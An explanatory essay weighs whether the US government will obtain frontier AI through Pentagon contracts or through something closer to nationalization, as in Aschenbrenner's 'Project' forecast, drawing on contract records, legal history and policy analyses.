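# Defense contracts or nationalization: how the US government may secure frontier AI

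## Aschenbrenner's forecast and the Pentagon's 2025 contracts

A few private companies make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2024 the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, in a national effort he called "the Project". Some people object that the government doesn't need to take charge, because it can buy frontier AI from the companies that make it. They point to the summer of 2025, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

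### The forecast

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. He then founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay. The Axios article *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* called it a useful synthesis of conversations in Silicon Valley but warned that Aschenbrenner, as an AI investor, was not disinterested.

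In *The Project*, the fourth chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Later in the chapter he widens the window slightly, writing that "by late 26/27/28 it will be underway". He expects an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. Since his window for the government project runs from late 2026 to the end of 2028, the lack of one in 2025 is no evidence against his forecast.

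Aschenbrenner expects the government to move late and then very fast. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when American officials played down Covid for weeks and Congress then appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. As AI improved each year, more scientists, executives and officials would come to believe that AGI is close. A frightening demonstration would follow, perhaps of a model that helps novices make bioweapons or one that hacks critical systems on its own. The discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading labs might add to the alarm. Around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and in Congress would start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.

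Aschenbrenner emphasizes that the original Manhattan Project also began slowly. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, the government set up an advisory committee on uranium, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to get $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort to build a bomb started only in December 1941. The comparison matters for the objection because, by this account, modest government spending is what one would expect in the years before a full-scale government project. It also makes the forecast harder to test before the forecast period ends.

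Aschenbrenner forecasts that once the government steps in, the leading labs will merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. A core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site, and the United States will form a coalition with other democracies.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", a prediction of what the government will do. In the same chapter, he also argues at length that the Project is the only sane option, mostly on grounds of security, safety and command. A reader can accept either the prediction or the argument without accepting the other.

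He is less definite about the legal form. He writes that the effort "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", with researchers on the military's payroll, though it might. Nationalization ordinarily means that the state takes ownership and control of a private company or industry. He expects "a more suave orchestration", in which the Pentagon's relationship with the labs might resemble its relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Defense contracting, or something like it, could set up a joint venture between the big cloud computing companies, the AI labs and the government, making the work "functionally a project of the national security state". The companies would pursue civilian uses of the technology once the dangerous period had passed, as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to develop the 707 airliner.

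In a footnote, Aschenbrenner compares the main version of his Project with the government's handling of nuclear weapons. Private companies help develop components for these weapons, but the government never lets a company possess a completed, assembled one. By comparison, he observes, the Project is "unprecedentedly privatized" for a technology he puts in the same class as weapons of mass destruction.

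The existence of contracts does not by itself refute Aschenbrenner's forecast, since he names them as a likely instrument of the Project. Separating three outcomes helps show what the 2025 awards are evidence for.

- State ownership: the government owns the labs and runs them. This is nationalization proper.
- A merged national effort: the labs may stay in private hands, but contracts bind them into one program, and the government directs what that program builds.
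- Separate purchases: competing companies each sell the government access to their models and related services. They keep their ownership, decide what to train, and may turn down terms they dislike.

Aschenbrenner's forecast covers both state ownership and the merged national effort, but he leans toward the merged effort. The objection predicts separate purchases. His comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin makes the distinction somewhat less clear, because those are separate companies that sell to the Pentagon and compete with each other. The merger and the government's direction would turn a set of defense contracts into the Project. Between separate purchases and a merged effort is what some writers call soft nationalization, in which the state gains control over a company through rules, contracts and pressure without owning it.

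### The awards

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose job is to speed up the military's adoption of data and AI, announced contract awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling". The contracts were intended "to develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). Agentic AI takes actions as well as producing text. *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, in Breaking Defense, explains that a generative model can plan a vacation, while an agent can also book the hotel with your credit card.

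Only three of the four awards were new that day. OpenAI's dated from a month earlier. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* lists it with the same value and almost word for word the same task, to develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". The next day, a CDAO official told DefenseScoop that partnerships with other frontier companies would follow within weeks (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*). The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* lists the new recipients as Anthropic, Google's public sector arm and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. It does not mention xAI, but by elimination the AIQ Phase award must be xAI's.

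CDAO described its policy as a "commercial-first approach". The Pentagon pays to adapt models that companies have already built for the general market to its own needs. The maker of a stealth fighter, by contrast, may sell it only to the government. Breaking Defense similarly contrasted commercial technology that anyone can buy with custom military research by dedicated defense contractors.

The companies described the deals differently. OpenAI (2025) called its award a pilot program and mentioned health care for service members, acquisition data and cyber defense. It said all uses had to be consistent with its usage policies, which a spokesperson told DefenseScoop prohibit using its tools to develop or use weapons. Anthropic promised working prototypes fine-tuned on the Pentagon's data, along with help in anticipating how adversaries might use AI. Kelly (2025), a vice president of Google's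 public sector business, announced a "$200 million-ceiling contract". xAI opened its products to every federal agency at the same time, as Axios reported in *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). OpenAI's condition on use is normal in contracting, where the seller has a say in the terms. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic quarreled openly over the seller's say.

### The kind of agreement

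All four awards are prototype other transaction agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that these legally binding contracts are exempt from many federal procurement laws, including those on competition, pricing and cost accounting. The Pentagon may use them for research, prototypes and follow-on production of successful prototypes. Officials and the company negotiate most of the terms from scratch, which suits firms that have never sold to the military and do not want to rebuild their accounting to start.

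Such flexible deals can leave the Pentagon with less oversight of a contractor's costs, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. But they are now routine. According to GAO, the Pentagon committed more than $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024, and of 18 weapon systems whose prototypes began this way, the plan for ten was to switch to standard contracts for production. OpenAI told DefenseScoop that its project could also lead to a production agreement.

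The law allows an ordinary prototype project to cost up to $500 million before the Pentagon's leadership must inform Congress and certify in writing that the project is essential to national security. The four awards, at $200 million each, are well under that limit. The law also lets the Pentagon structure such agreements as joint ventures or consortia, and the Congressional Research Service notes that consortia receive roughly half of the money. A merged national effort could therefore begin with the same legal instrument that CDAO used in 2025, although CDAO used it to sign separate agreements with four rivals.

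### What the ceiling means

A ceiling is the most that the government may spend under an award, while an obligation is the amount it has legally committed. According to the official notices, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company at the time of award, or 1 percent of the ceiling. The four obligations total just under $8 million, compared with a combined ceiling of $800 million. The Pentagon will spend the full $800 million only if it exercises all its options on all four agreements, which Breaking Defense cautioned "isn't guaranteed".

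Later records give little sign that the Pentagon's commitments rose. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a database entry that reproduces the federal record of OpenAI's award, shows total obligations of about $2.0 million as of March 31, 2026, more than nine months after the award began. An amendment raised the award's potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The entries for the other companies date from August 2025, so they cannot show what the Pentagon committed afterwards. Spending through other agreements might not appear in any of these records.

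Even the full $800 million would have been small for both the companies and the Pentagon. Breaking Defense compared it with OpenAI's annualized revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, the $40 billion OpenAI had raised from investors that March, and a Pentagon budget of roughly a trillion dollars a year. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions for the Project. By scale, the 2025 awards are a different kind of undertaking, although his account of Fermi's $6,000 shows that scale can change within a few years.

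The Pentagon's notices give July 2026 as the estimated completion date for all four awards, about a year's work, but Anthropic announced a two-year agreement. Federal records support two years. HigherGov lists the awards to Anthropic (HQ08832590014), Google (HQ08832590013) and AIQ Phase (HQ08832590015) as running from July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027. OpenAI's award originally ended on June 15, 2026, but an amendment extended it to June 15, 2027.

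### What the Pentagon bought

The announcements left the deliverables vague. More detail came in September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract papers. The news site had obtained them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

The agreements center on prototypes, tools meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The companies also agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best large language models. The Intercept found so much advice and information exchange in the deals that it concluded they went far beyond a sale of software. Under an information-sharing provision in all four agreements, the Pentagon may give the companies test datasets, briefings on its missions and the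 threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where they think the technology is heading, and comment on its AI strategy. Google was also to report on the AI tactics of US adversaries and lead seminars on responsible use.

Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a simulated crisis. The companies were also to give the Pentagon forecasts of the risks that future models might pose, so that it could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objected to the forecasts in particular. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that the forecasts they have published so far have little evidence behind them.

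Aschenbrenner worries that the government will not realize what is happening until an intelligence explosion has begun. With the risk forecasts, the Pentagon was paying for early warning, though from the same companies that were selling it AI.

The Intercept's account of the released text mentions no government stake in any company, no transfer of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and no government authority over what the companies train. The Pentagon does gain some influence. Under one clause, its briefings may "inform development / release of technologies", and another describes expected "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. But explaining its needs to suppliers does not give the Pentagon control of their laboratories, and nothing in these passages joins the four companies into one program. The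 passages are consistent with separate purchases that involve closer collaboration than the public announcements suggested.

The papers have large gaps, however. The government blacked out many passages, including descriptions of deliverables added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Conditions on how a company trains or adapts a model for the military would be much easier to hide than a change of ownership, which would be hard to conceal in companies that depend on outside investors. Some of the released text may not be binding either. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both say an updated version of OpenAI's agreement among the papers was only a draft. A government lawyer had first confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation.

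## The case that contracts are enough

The four awards of 2025 were small, separate purchases. The objection to Aschenbrenner's forecast is that the government can keep buying this way as AI improves. The argument has four steps, and different people defend each one.

1. The government wants frontier AI's abilities and control over some of its uses, but it has little need to own the companies. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis took this view in 2024: "ownership of frontier AI is not the same as control of frontier AI".
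2. Contracts can supply both the abilities and the control. The Pentagon acts on this belief. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, and said American leadership depends on developers that allow "the full and effective use of their capabilities" in its missions.
3. Seizing a company would be expensive and legally difficult, and might ruin it. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the center-right Foundation for American Innovation, considers outright purchase implausible for two of these reasons, as Ufberg reported in *What AI nationalization could really look like* (2026). The companies cost too much, and the government would probably damage what it was trying to control.
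4. The government will therefore keep buying from private companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* comes close to this conclusion. It predicts a regime like the defense industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in a crisis, because that "fits the American system better than outright ownership".

None of these writers argues directly from the 2025 awards that there will be no Project. Cheng and Katzke wrote before the awards were made. Hammond and the Cairo Review essay treat contracts as one tool among several, alongside export controls, security rules and pressure from the White House. The claim that contracts alone are enough has the least support of the four claims.

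### Soft nationalization

Cheng and Katzke, writing partly in answer to Aschenbrenner, called predictions of a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive" because nuclear research never had a comparable industry around it. By their count, frontier AI had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and had tied their AI labs so closely to the rest of the business that the government could hardly take one without the other. Cheng and Katzke also expected policymakers to see a takeover as a threat to America's lead, since it would remove the competition that had helped produce that lead.

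In their account, the government needs control over particular matters, such as cyber operations, weapons development and China's access to the technology. It has much less reason to care how a company runs its consumer business. They expect officials to add controls one at a time as security worries grow, and to turn to full nationalization only "as a last resort". They call this gradual build-up soft nationalization, and list thirteen sets of policy levers for it in four groups.

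| Group | Lighter levers | Heavier levers |
|---|---|---|
| Management and governance | Monitoring, government liaisons inside labs, one-off contracts | Government-appointed executives, a single federal agency that absorbs AI teams |
| Operations | Reports on large training runs, checks on customers | Approval before training, a government agency as sole distributor |
| Security and containment | Staff clearances, cybersecurity audits | Classified research, government employment of key staff |
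| Finance | Limits on profit shifting, minority stakes | Majority ownership, full purchase |

One-off contracts are among the lightest levers in one row of Cheng and Katzke's table, and many of the heavier levers involve compulsion. Cheng and Katzke therefore give good reasons to think the government can get what it wants without ownership, but much weaker reasons to think it can do so by contract alone. One reader told them that contracts by themselves were too mild to count as soft nationalization.

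Their argument is also compatible with part of Aschenbrenner's forecast. They read him as predicting that the government would nationalize all frontier research, but he did not go that far. They disagree more clearly with his prediction that the leading labs would merge, which they consider "legally, politically, and practically unlikely".

They do allow for government ownership in extreme cases. The most severe of their three scenarios takes place in 2035, when a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses. The government buys all the startup's shares, pays off the investors and brings the staff into a national agency. A startup is much easier to take over than Google, so the scenario is little help in judging whether the government could do the same to a frontier lab.

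A critic replied that the obstacles would matter little once officials became frightened enough of superintelligence, because they would find the money and a legal route. Cheng and Katzke's side answered that governments might take three to five years to become as concerned as AI researchers, and would try many of the lighter measures in the meantime. This answer is reasonable, but it implies that soft nationalization could lead to the Project instead of replacing it, if officials escalate only after lighter measures fail.

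### Obstacles to seizure

A president who wanted to seize an AI company would need the legal power to do it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not cut off military supplies. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to order the seizure had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to the president.

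The ruling restrains a president who acts alone, but Congress could still authorize a takeover. The law is less clear on milder forms of compulsion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that the act's ambiguities "cut both ways".

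Even with Congress's approval, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation for any private property it took for public use. Courts usually measure that compensation by market value. In their 2026 Atlantic analysis, *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, Wong and Shroff count this requirement among the main constitutional hurdles.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, made the same point about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would make the largest AI companies hand over half their stock as a one-time tax. Citing the law professor Ilya Somin, it argued that the bill would probably violate the amendment, whatever the transfer was called. Sanders wants to share AI's wealth, but the government must also compensate owners when it seizes property for national defense.

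Nationalization would cost an enormous amount. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, November 19, 2026. That is well above the Pentagon's annual budget, and Anthropic is only one of the companies that a national effort would need. Still, Aschenbrenner assumes that Congress will appropriate trillions. The government would also get a valuable asset, as long as the company kept its value under new owners.

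Nationalizing a frontier AI lab might not secure its capabilities, because the staff could leave. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who did technical work at such a lab for a few years, argues that much of what keeps a lab at the frontier is the unwritten judgment of a small number of researchers. Many of them are already rich, and California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so they are free to join a rival. Meta hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, by jhallard's account, still failed to rejoin the leaders.

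jhallard imagines the government demanding more and more from an unwilling lab. The government first forces the lab to hand over an existing model, which falls behind the best commercial models within a quarter. It then compels the lab to train a version that refuses fewer military requests. The lab delivers late, and a few senior researchers resign. Investors worry about political risk, so the lab struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government bails it out in return for board seats, and more staff and customers leave. By the end, the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

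This story is plausible, but jhallard invented the details, and it assumes that researchers have somewhere better to go. A merger of all the leading labs would leave them fewer places to work. Jhallard concedes that automation could weaken their position further. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people may break under pressure, while a lab with 15 executives and mostly automated research would look more like an ordinary defense contractor. Aschenbrenner expects the Project to take shape around the time AI begins to automate AI research, when the threat to resign would be losing its force.

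The obstacles to seizure don't apply in the same way to shares a company gives up willingly, and some officials have shown interest in those. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, cites reports of early talks about shares or profits between senior Trump administration officials and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026), industry sources put a possible donation of OpenAI stock at 1 to 5 percent. The administration would probably need Congress's permission to hold the stock, or would have to place it with a separate government-affiliated body.

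Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* groups such ideas with Washington's stake in the chipmaker Intel and calls the approach "strategic capitalism". A stake of a few percent would bring in money but little power over what a lab trains. Sanders's bill would go much further, with voting rights and board seats. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked it as nationalization. The claim that the government doesn't want ownership therefore needs qualifying, because some officials may want a share of the profits, though that is different from wanting to run the labs.

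### The agreements of May 2026

While people debated ownership, the Pentagon bought access to more models. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements to put AI from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX on its classified networks. SpaceX had by then absorbed xAI, and Reflection is a young company backed by NVIDIA. Oracle joined the list a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements cover networks for secret data and the Pentagon's most highly classified systems.

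The year before, Anthropic was the only one of the Pentagon's early AI partners with models in classified work, through the data company Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Unclassified use had grown quickly too. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, in December 2025, and said five months later that more than 1.3 million people had used it. At the end of August, Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reported that the platform offered models from three of the four companies with 2025 awards.

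Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the May agreements were "long overdue". She said models have different strengths and change quickly, so staff should be able to compare several. She added that staff need training, because people tend to hand too much over to machines.

At the time of the announcement, some companies were still settling the details of their contracts. The Pentagon gave no date for when the models would be available and did not disclose how much it was paying, "if anything", as Breaking Defense put it. The agreements are good evidence that the Pentagon can get frontier models into secret work without owning a lab, but not that it is spending much more or has gained any say over what the companies train.

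For supporters of the objection, the May agreements show that contracts work, but they could equally be a step toward tighter control in the sequence the Cairo Review essay describes. The essay expects the government to move from gathering information about models, to setting conditions on their release, to drawing labs into classified work and making them depend on government business. In this sequence, outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if all these steps fail or a crisis comes.

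### The Pentagon as a small customer

Aschenbrenner compared the Pentagon's future relationship with AI labs to its relationship with Lockheed Martin, and the Cairo Review essay also uses the defense industry as its model. But the Pentagon has leverage over Lockheed that it lacks over AI companies, because it pays for most of what Lockheed makes. Lockheed reported sales of $71 billion in 2024. The US government accounted for about 73 percent of them, and the Pentagon alone for nearly two thirds.

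Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of November 2. OpenAI had $10 billion that quarter, according to The Next Web. If the Pentagon spent the whole $200 million ceiling of a 2025 award evenly over two years, it would pay $25 million a quarter, which is about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue or 0.25 percent of OpenAI's.

The Pentagon's importance as a customer has also fallen quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's award began, $25 million would have been about 1.8 percent of the company's revenue. A year later, the same amount would have been about a twelfth of that share because Anthropic had so many other customers.

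These figures are rough. They leave out sales to other agencies and through partners such as Palantir, as well as anything OpenAI earns from the May agreements, but they also assume that the Pentagon spends the full ceiling, which it may never do. No plausible correction would make the Pentagon as important to the AI companies as it is to Lockheed. To supply two thirds of Anthropic's revenue while everyone else kept buying, the Pentagon would have to spend about $34 billion a quarter, or more than an eighth of its budget over a year.

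The comparison with Lockheed weakens the objection. Defense contracts give the Pentagon a great deal of control over Lockheed, which can hardly refuse the customer that pays for most of its work. Frontier AI labs don't depend on defense contracts, so they can turn down a contract term and lose very little revenue, unless the government punishes them in some other way.

The best reply is that a small customer can still get the terms it wants if it can buy elsewhere. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended the May agreements on these grounds, telling CNBC that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the Pentagon had therefore looked for both open-source and proprietary models. All eight companies agreed to "lawful operational use", so one company's refusal need not leave the Pentagon without a supplier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all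 classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified work off Anthropic's models.

Competition among suppliers works well when the Pentagon wants terms that at least one good supplier will accept. It works less well if all the suppliers refuse the same thing, or if the Pentagon wants to influence what they train next, because it gives the Pentagon a choice only among the models on offer. It also depends on rivals having models that are about equally good. Breaking Defense reported that in the spring of 2026, while the administration was trying to ban Anthropic from government work, the National Security Agency was using the company's unreleased Mythos model, known for its cyber warfare capabilities.

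## The case that contracts will not be enough for more capable AI

The Pentagon's contracts of 2025 and 2026 bought tools for its staff, whereas Aschenbrenner's forecast is about superintelligence. People who accept the forecast can argue that more capable AI will create needs that a purchase can't meet, or that a big enough contract would itself be the Project. They can also point out that contracts signed in 2025 came too early to refute a forecast for late 2026 to 2028.

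### What the government needs as AI improves

If AI remains a useful assistant that drafts, searches and writes code, the Pentagon will need good models on its own networks, terms that permit its work and a choice of suppliers. It can buy all of these, and by May 2026 it had agreements for most of them. If one company refuses a term, the Pentagon loses one of several assistants. The objection to Aschenbrenner is strong for AI of this kind.

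The government's needs change once AI can do AI research. A lab whose models help build better models could quickly outpace its rivals, and a foreign government that stole the weights could use them for AI research as well as for the model's other uses. Officials would want to know what labs had built before it went on sale, protect it from spies, and perhaps slow its development. Buying a model gives the government use of the finished product, but most of these needs concern work inside the lab. The Cairo Review's essay lists four possible triggers for tighter state control, including "loss of visibility," in which officials learn too late of a major training run or a jump in capability. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements included briefings and risk forecasts, but it has to trust the companies to tell it everything important.

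AI might eventually decide wars. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. The government would then want to be sure that it could use the AI in a crisis, that its enemies could not, and that its own officials gave the orders. Few governments would let a supplier refuse them the use of a decisive weapon, even if such a refusal is only a nuisance when the product is an assistant. The Cairo Review essay predicts that labs will stay private, but that the state will demand "assured access and override rights" if the military comes to depend on frontier models.

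Supporters of contracting can answer that the government already controls powerful weapons without owning the companies that make them. The law allows Boeing to sell stealth fighters only to the government, and it could restrict an AI model in the same way. This would work for a model built only for the military, but it would be much harder with a general-purpose model, because the lab would have to give up a commercial product and would still hold the weights. The government is stricter with nuclear weapons and never lets a contractor hold a finished one. The choice between contracts and nationalization therefore depends largely on whether officials come to see superintelligence as more like a stealth fighter or a nuclear weapon.

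### Keeping the weights from spies

Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for the Project and thinks security alone might justify it. He doubts that any private company could keep its weights safe if stealing them became the top priority of China's intelligence service. He wants extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, who would work in secure facilities and have less freedom to leave. The government would also have to guard the data centers.

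*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) investigated how far the labs were from that standard. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent 12 months interviewing more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals and staff at leading labs. In November 2024 they toured an AI data center with former special forces operators. The team identified an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months, although fixing the weakness would be fairly cheap. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws that together allowed someone to reach and copy the weights of the company's most valuable model. By this account, OpenAI left the flaws open for months after staff reported them.

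Harris and Harris concluded that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Readers can't check most of the evidence, because the sources are mostly anonymous and long passages of the published version are redacted. They cite some public cases, including a former Google engineer who passed AI secrets to Chinese companies, but their claim about every lab relies heavily on the judgment of former officials. Some of their sources were whistleblowers, who may have seen the worst of their employers' security. Researchers also told them that security had improved somewhat over the previous year.

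Contracts could fix part of the problem. Harris and Harris found that data center operators usually take their security requirements from contracts with customers, so the government could ask for stricter security in its own contracts. It could pay for cleared staff, isolated networks, inspections, separate sites and exclusive use of a model. Harris and Harris recommend staffing secure data centers with cleared contractors.

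But the lab would have to agree, and strict security slows research. One senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad, and many of them might struggle to get clearances. Pentagon business is also too small a share of the labs' revenue to make up for such losses on its own.

Even a lab that cooperates with the government can protect only its own secrets. Researchers told Harris and Harris that one expert could give another an idea that makes training ten times more efficient in ten minutes of conversation. If several labs know the idea, spies can get it from whichever lab has the weakest security, even if that lab never signed a government contract.

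### Command, pace and computing power

Aschenbrenner also wants superintelligence under a lawful chain of command. He fears that the chief executive of a private lab could use it to overthrow the government, or that an unvetted employee could misuse it unnoticed. A contract could specify which officials may give orders to the government's copy of a model and which orders need a second signature. But it could extend such rules to the company's own copy only if the company accepted government oversight of its internal work.

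Harris and Harris worry that government command might give a political appointee in charge of superintelligence more power than any leader in history. Supporters of contracting could say that several private labs would be a check on such a person. Aschenbrenner replies that Americans restrain the government's nuclear arsenal through courts, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders, not by giving private companies arsenals too. He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the Project's key officials. This is a good argument for public control over how people use the AI, but that control wouldn't necessarily require the labs to merge.

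The case for a merger is stronger on the pace of development. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety, for instance by delaying a training run three months if tests of a model look worrying. The government could pay a lab to wait, but the lab would lose ground to any rival that carried on. The government could instead offer every lab the same contract, to take effect only when all had signed, but the last lab to sign could demand a very high price, and antitrust law might complicate a joint pause. Aschenbrenner expects only two or three leading developers by then, which would make a deal easier to reach but each refusal more serious.

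He also wants to pool the country's best researchers and "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips used to train AI). The government can rent computing power or pay for new data centers, but existing chips are harder to get because rival labs need them for their own models and customers. To get them quickly, the government would have to outbid those customers or use compulsory powers such as the Defense Production Act.

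Congress could close some of these gaps with a law that bound every lab to the same security rules or let officials order a pause. Passing such a law would mean accepting that contracts alone are not enough, but the companies would remain separate. Aschenbrenner's case for the Project over regulation depends heavily on speed. He thinks regulation might work if AI develops slowly, but in an intelligence explosion he expects the situation to change every week and officials to face urgent decisions that the rules had not anticipated.

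### Contracts as the form of the Project

Some officials have imagined a national AGI program set up by contract, much like Aschenbrenner's joint venture. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report to Congress, calls for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It asks Congress to fund the program and to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The recommendation does not call for the government to own the companies.

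In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said the program "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies". He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program were also contracts with industry. Besides contracts, the commissioners wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the highest priority under the rules for defense orders, so that suppliers would have to fill the program's orders first.

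Kuiken was right that companies did much of the Manhattan Project's work. According to the Department of Energy's history, the engineering firm Stone & Webster designed and built a huge uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, wanted the chemical company DuPont to produce plutonium. DuPont's directors feared that the project would fail or cause a disaster, and that the public would call them war profiteers again, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. They agreed after Groves appealed to their patriotism, but insisted on a fee of only one dollar.

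The government, however, owned the plant that DuPont built at Hanford, Washington, and paid all the costs, as described in Time's *How to Make a Buck*. Under the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, DuPont recommended the equipment, scientists at the University of Chicago agreed to it, and the government accepted it. The National Park Service's *About Hanford* explains that the government also used its war powers to take the land, in an area where about 1,500 people lived.

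| | Hanford | The 2025 AI awards |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the main facilities | The government | The companies and their suppliers |
| Control over what to build | The Army, with advice from DuPont and scientists | The companies, apart from the Pentagon's prototypes |
| Main source of money | The government | Investors and commercial customers |
| If a contractor leaves | The government keeps the plant and hires another operator | The Pentagon turns to a rival's model |

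The government had to replace some nuclear weapons contractors. General Electric later took over Hanford from DuPont. When the University of California declined to continue running the Sandia weapons laboratory in 1948, Western Electric replaced it, according to Davis's *GOCO History in DOE*. The government could change operators because it owned the sites. An AI lab that left a government program today would take its model weights and most of its researchers with it, unless the contract had given the government a copy of the model and staff who could run it.

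This arrangement also helps with a doubt that Aschenbrenner shares with his critics about whether the government could run a project competently. He expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and calls its competence perhaps the most important thing still undecided. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted didn't think the government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore propose a partnership with the labs, in which a department would supervise and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

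The wartime government had a similar problem. Davis, a former deputy secretary of energy, writes that it would probably have been "nearly impossible" to recruit the managers and scientists it needed as government employees, even during a war. They worked for the contractors instead. The government still uses this model for its national laboratories, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. The government sets the research goals and controls security and safety, while private organizations handle daily operations.

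Contracts could create the Project if they brought the leading labs into one program, with officials directing what the labs trained. Size alone wouldn't be enough, because the Pentagon could spend $100 billion on ordinary subscriptions and have no more say over the next model than any other large customer. A contract that gave officials that direction could qualify at a much smaller size.

Without a test of this kind, almost any large AI venture could count as confirming Aschenbrenner's prediction. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, describes Stargate as apparently a step toward a new Manhattan Project. President Trump announced the $500 billion data center venture in January 2025, but OpenAI, Oracle and two other firms committed the money. Its planned spending of roughly $100 billion a year is a share of today's economy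 comparable to the Manhattan Project's share at its peak, but a private venture of any size is poor evidence that the government is taking charge.

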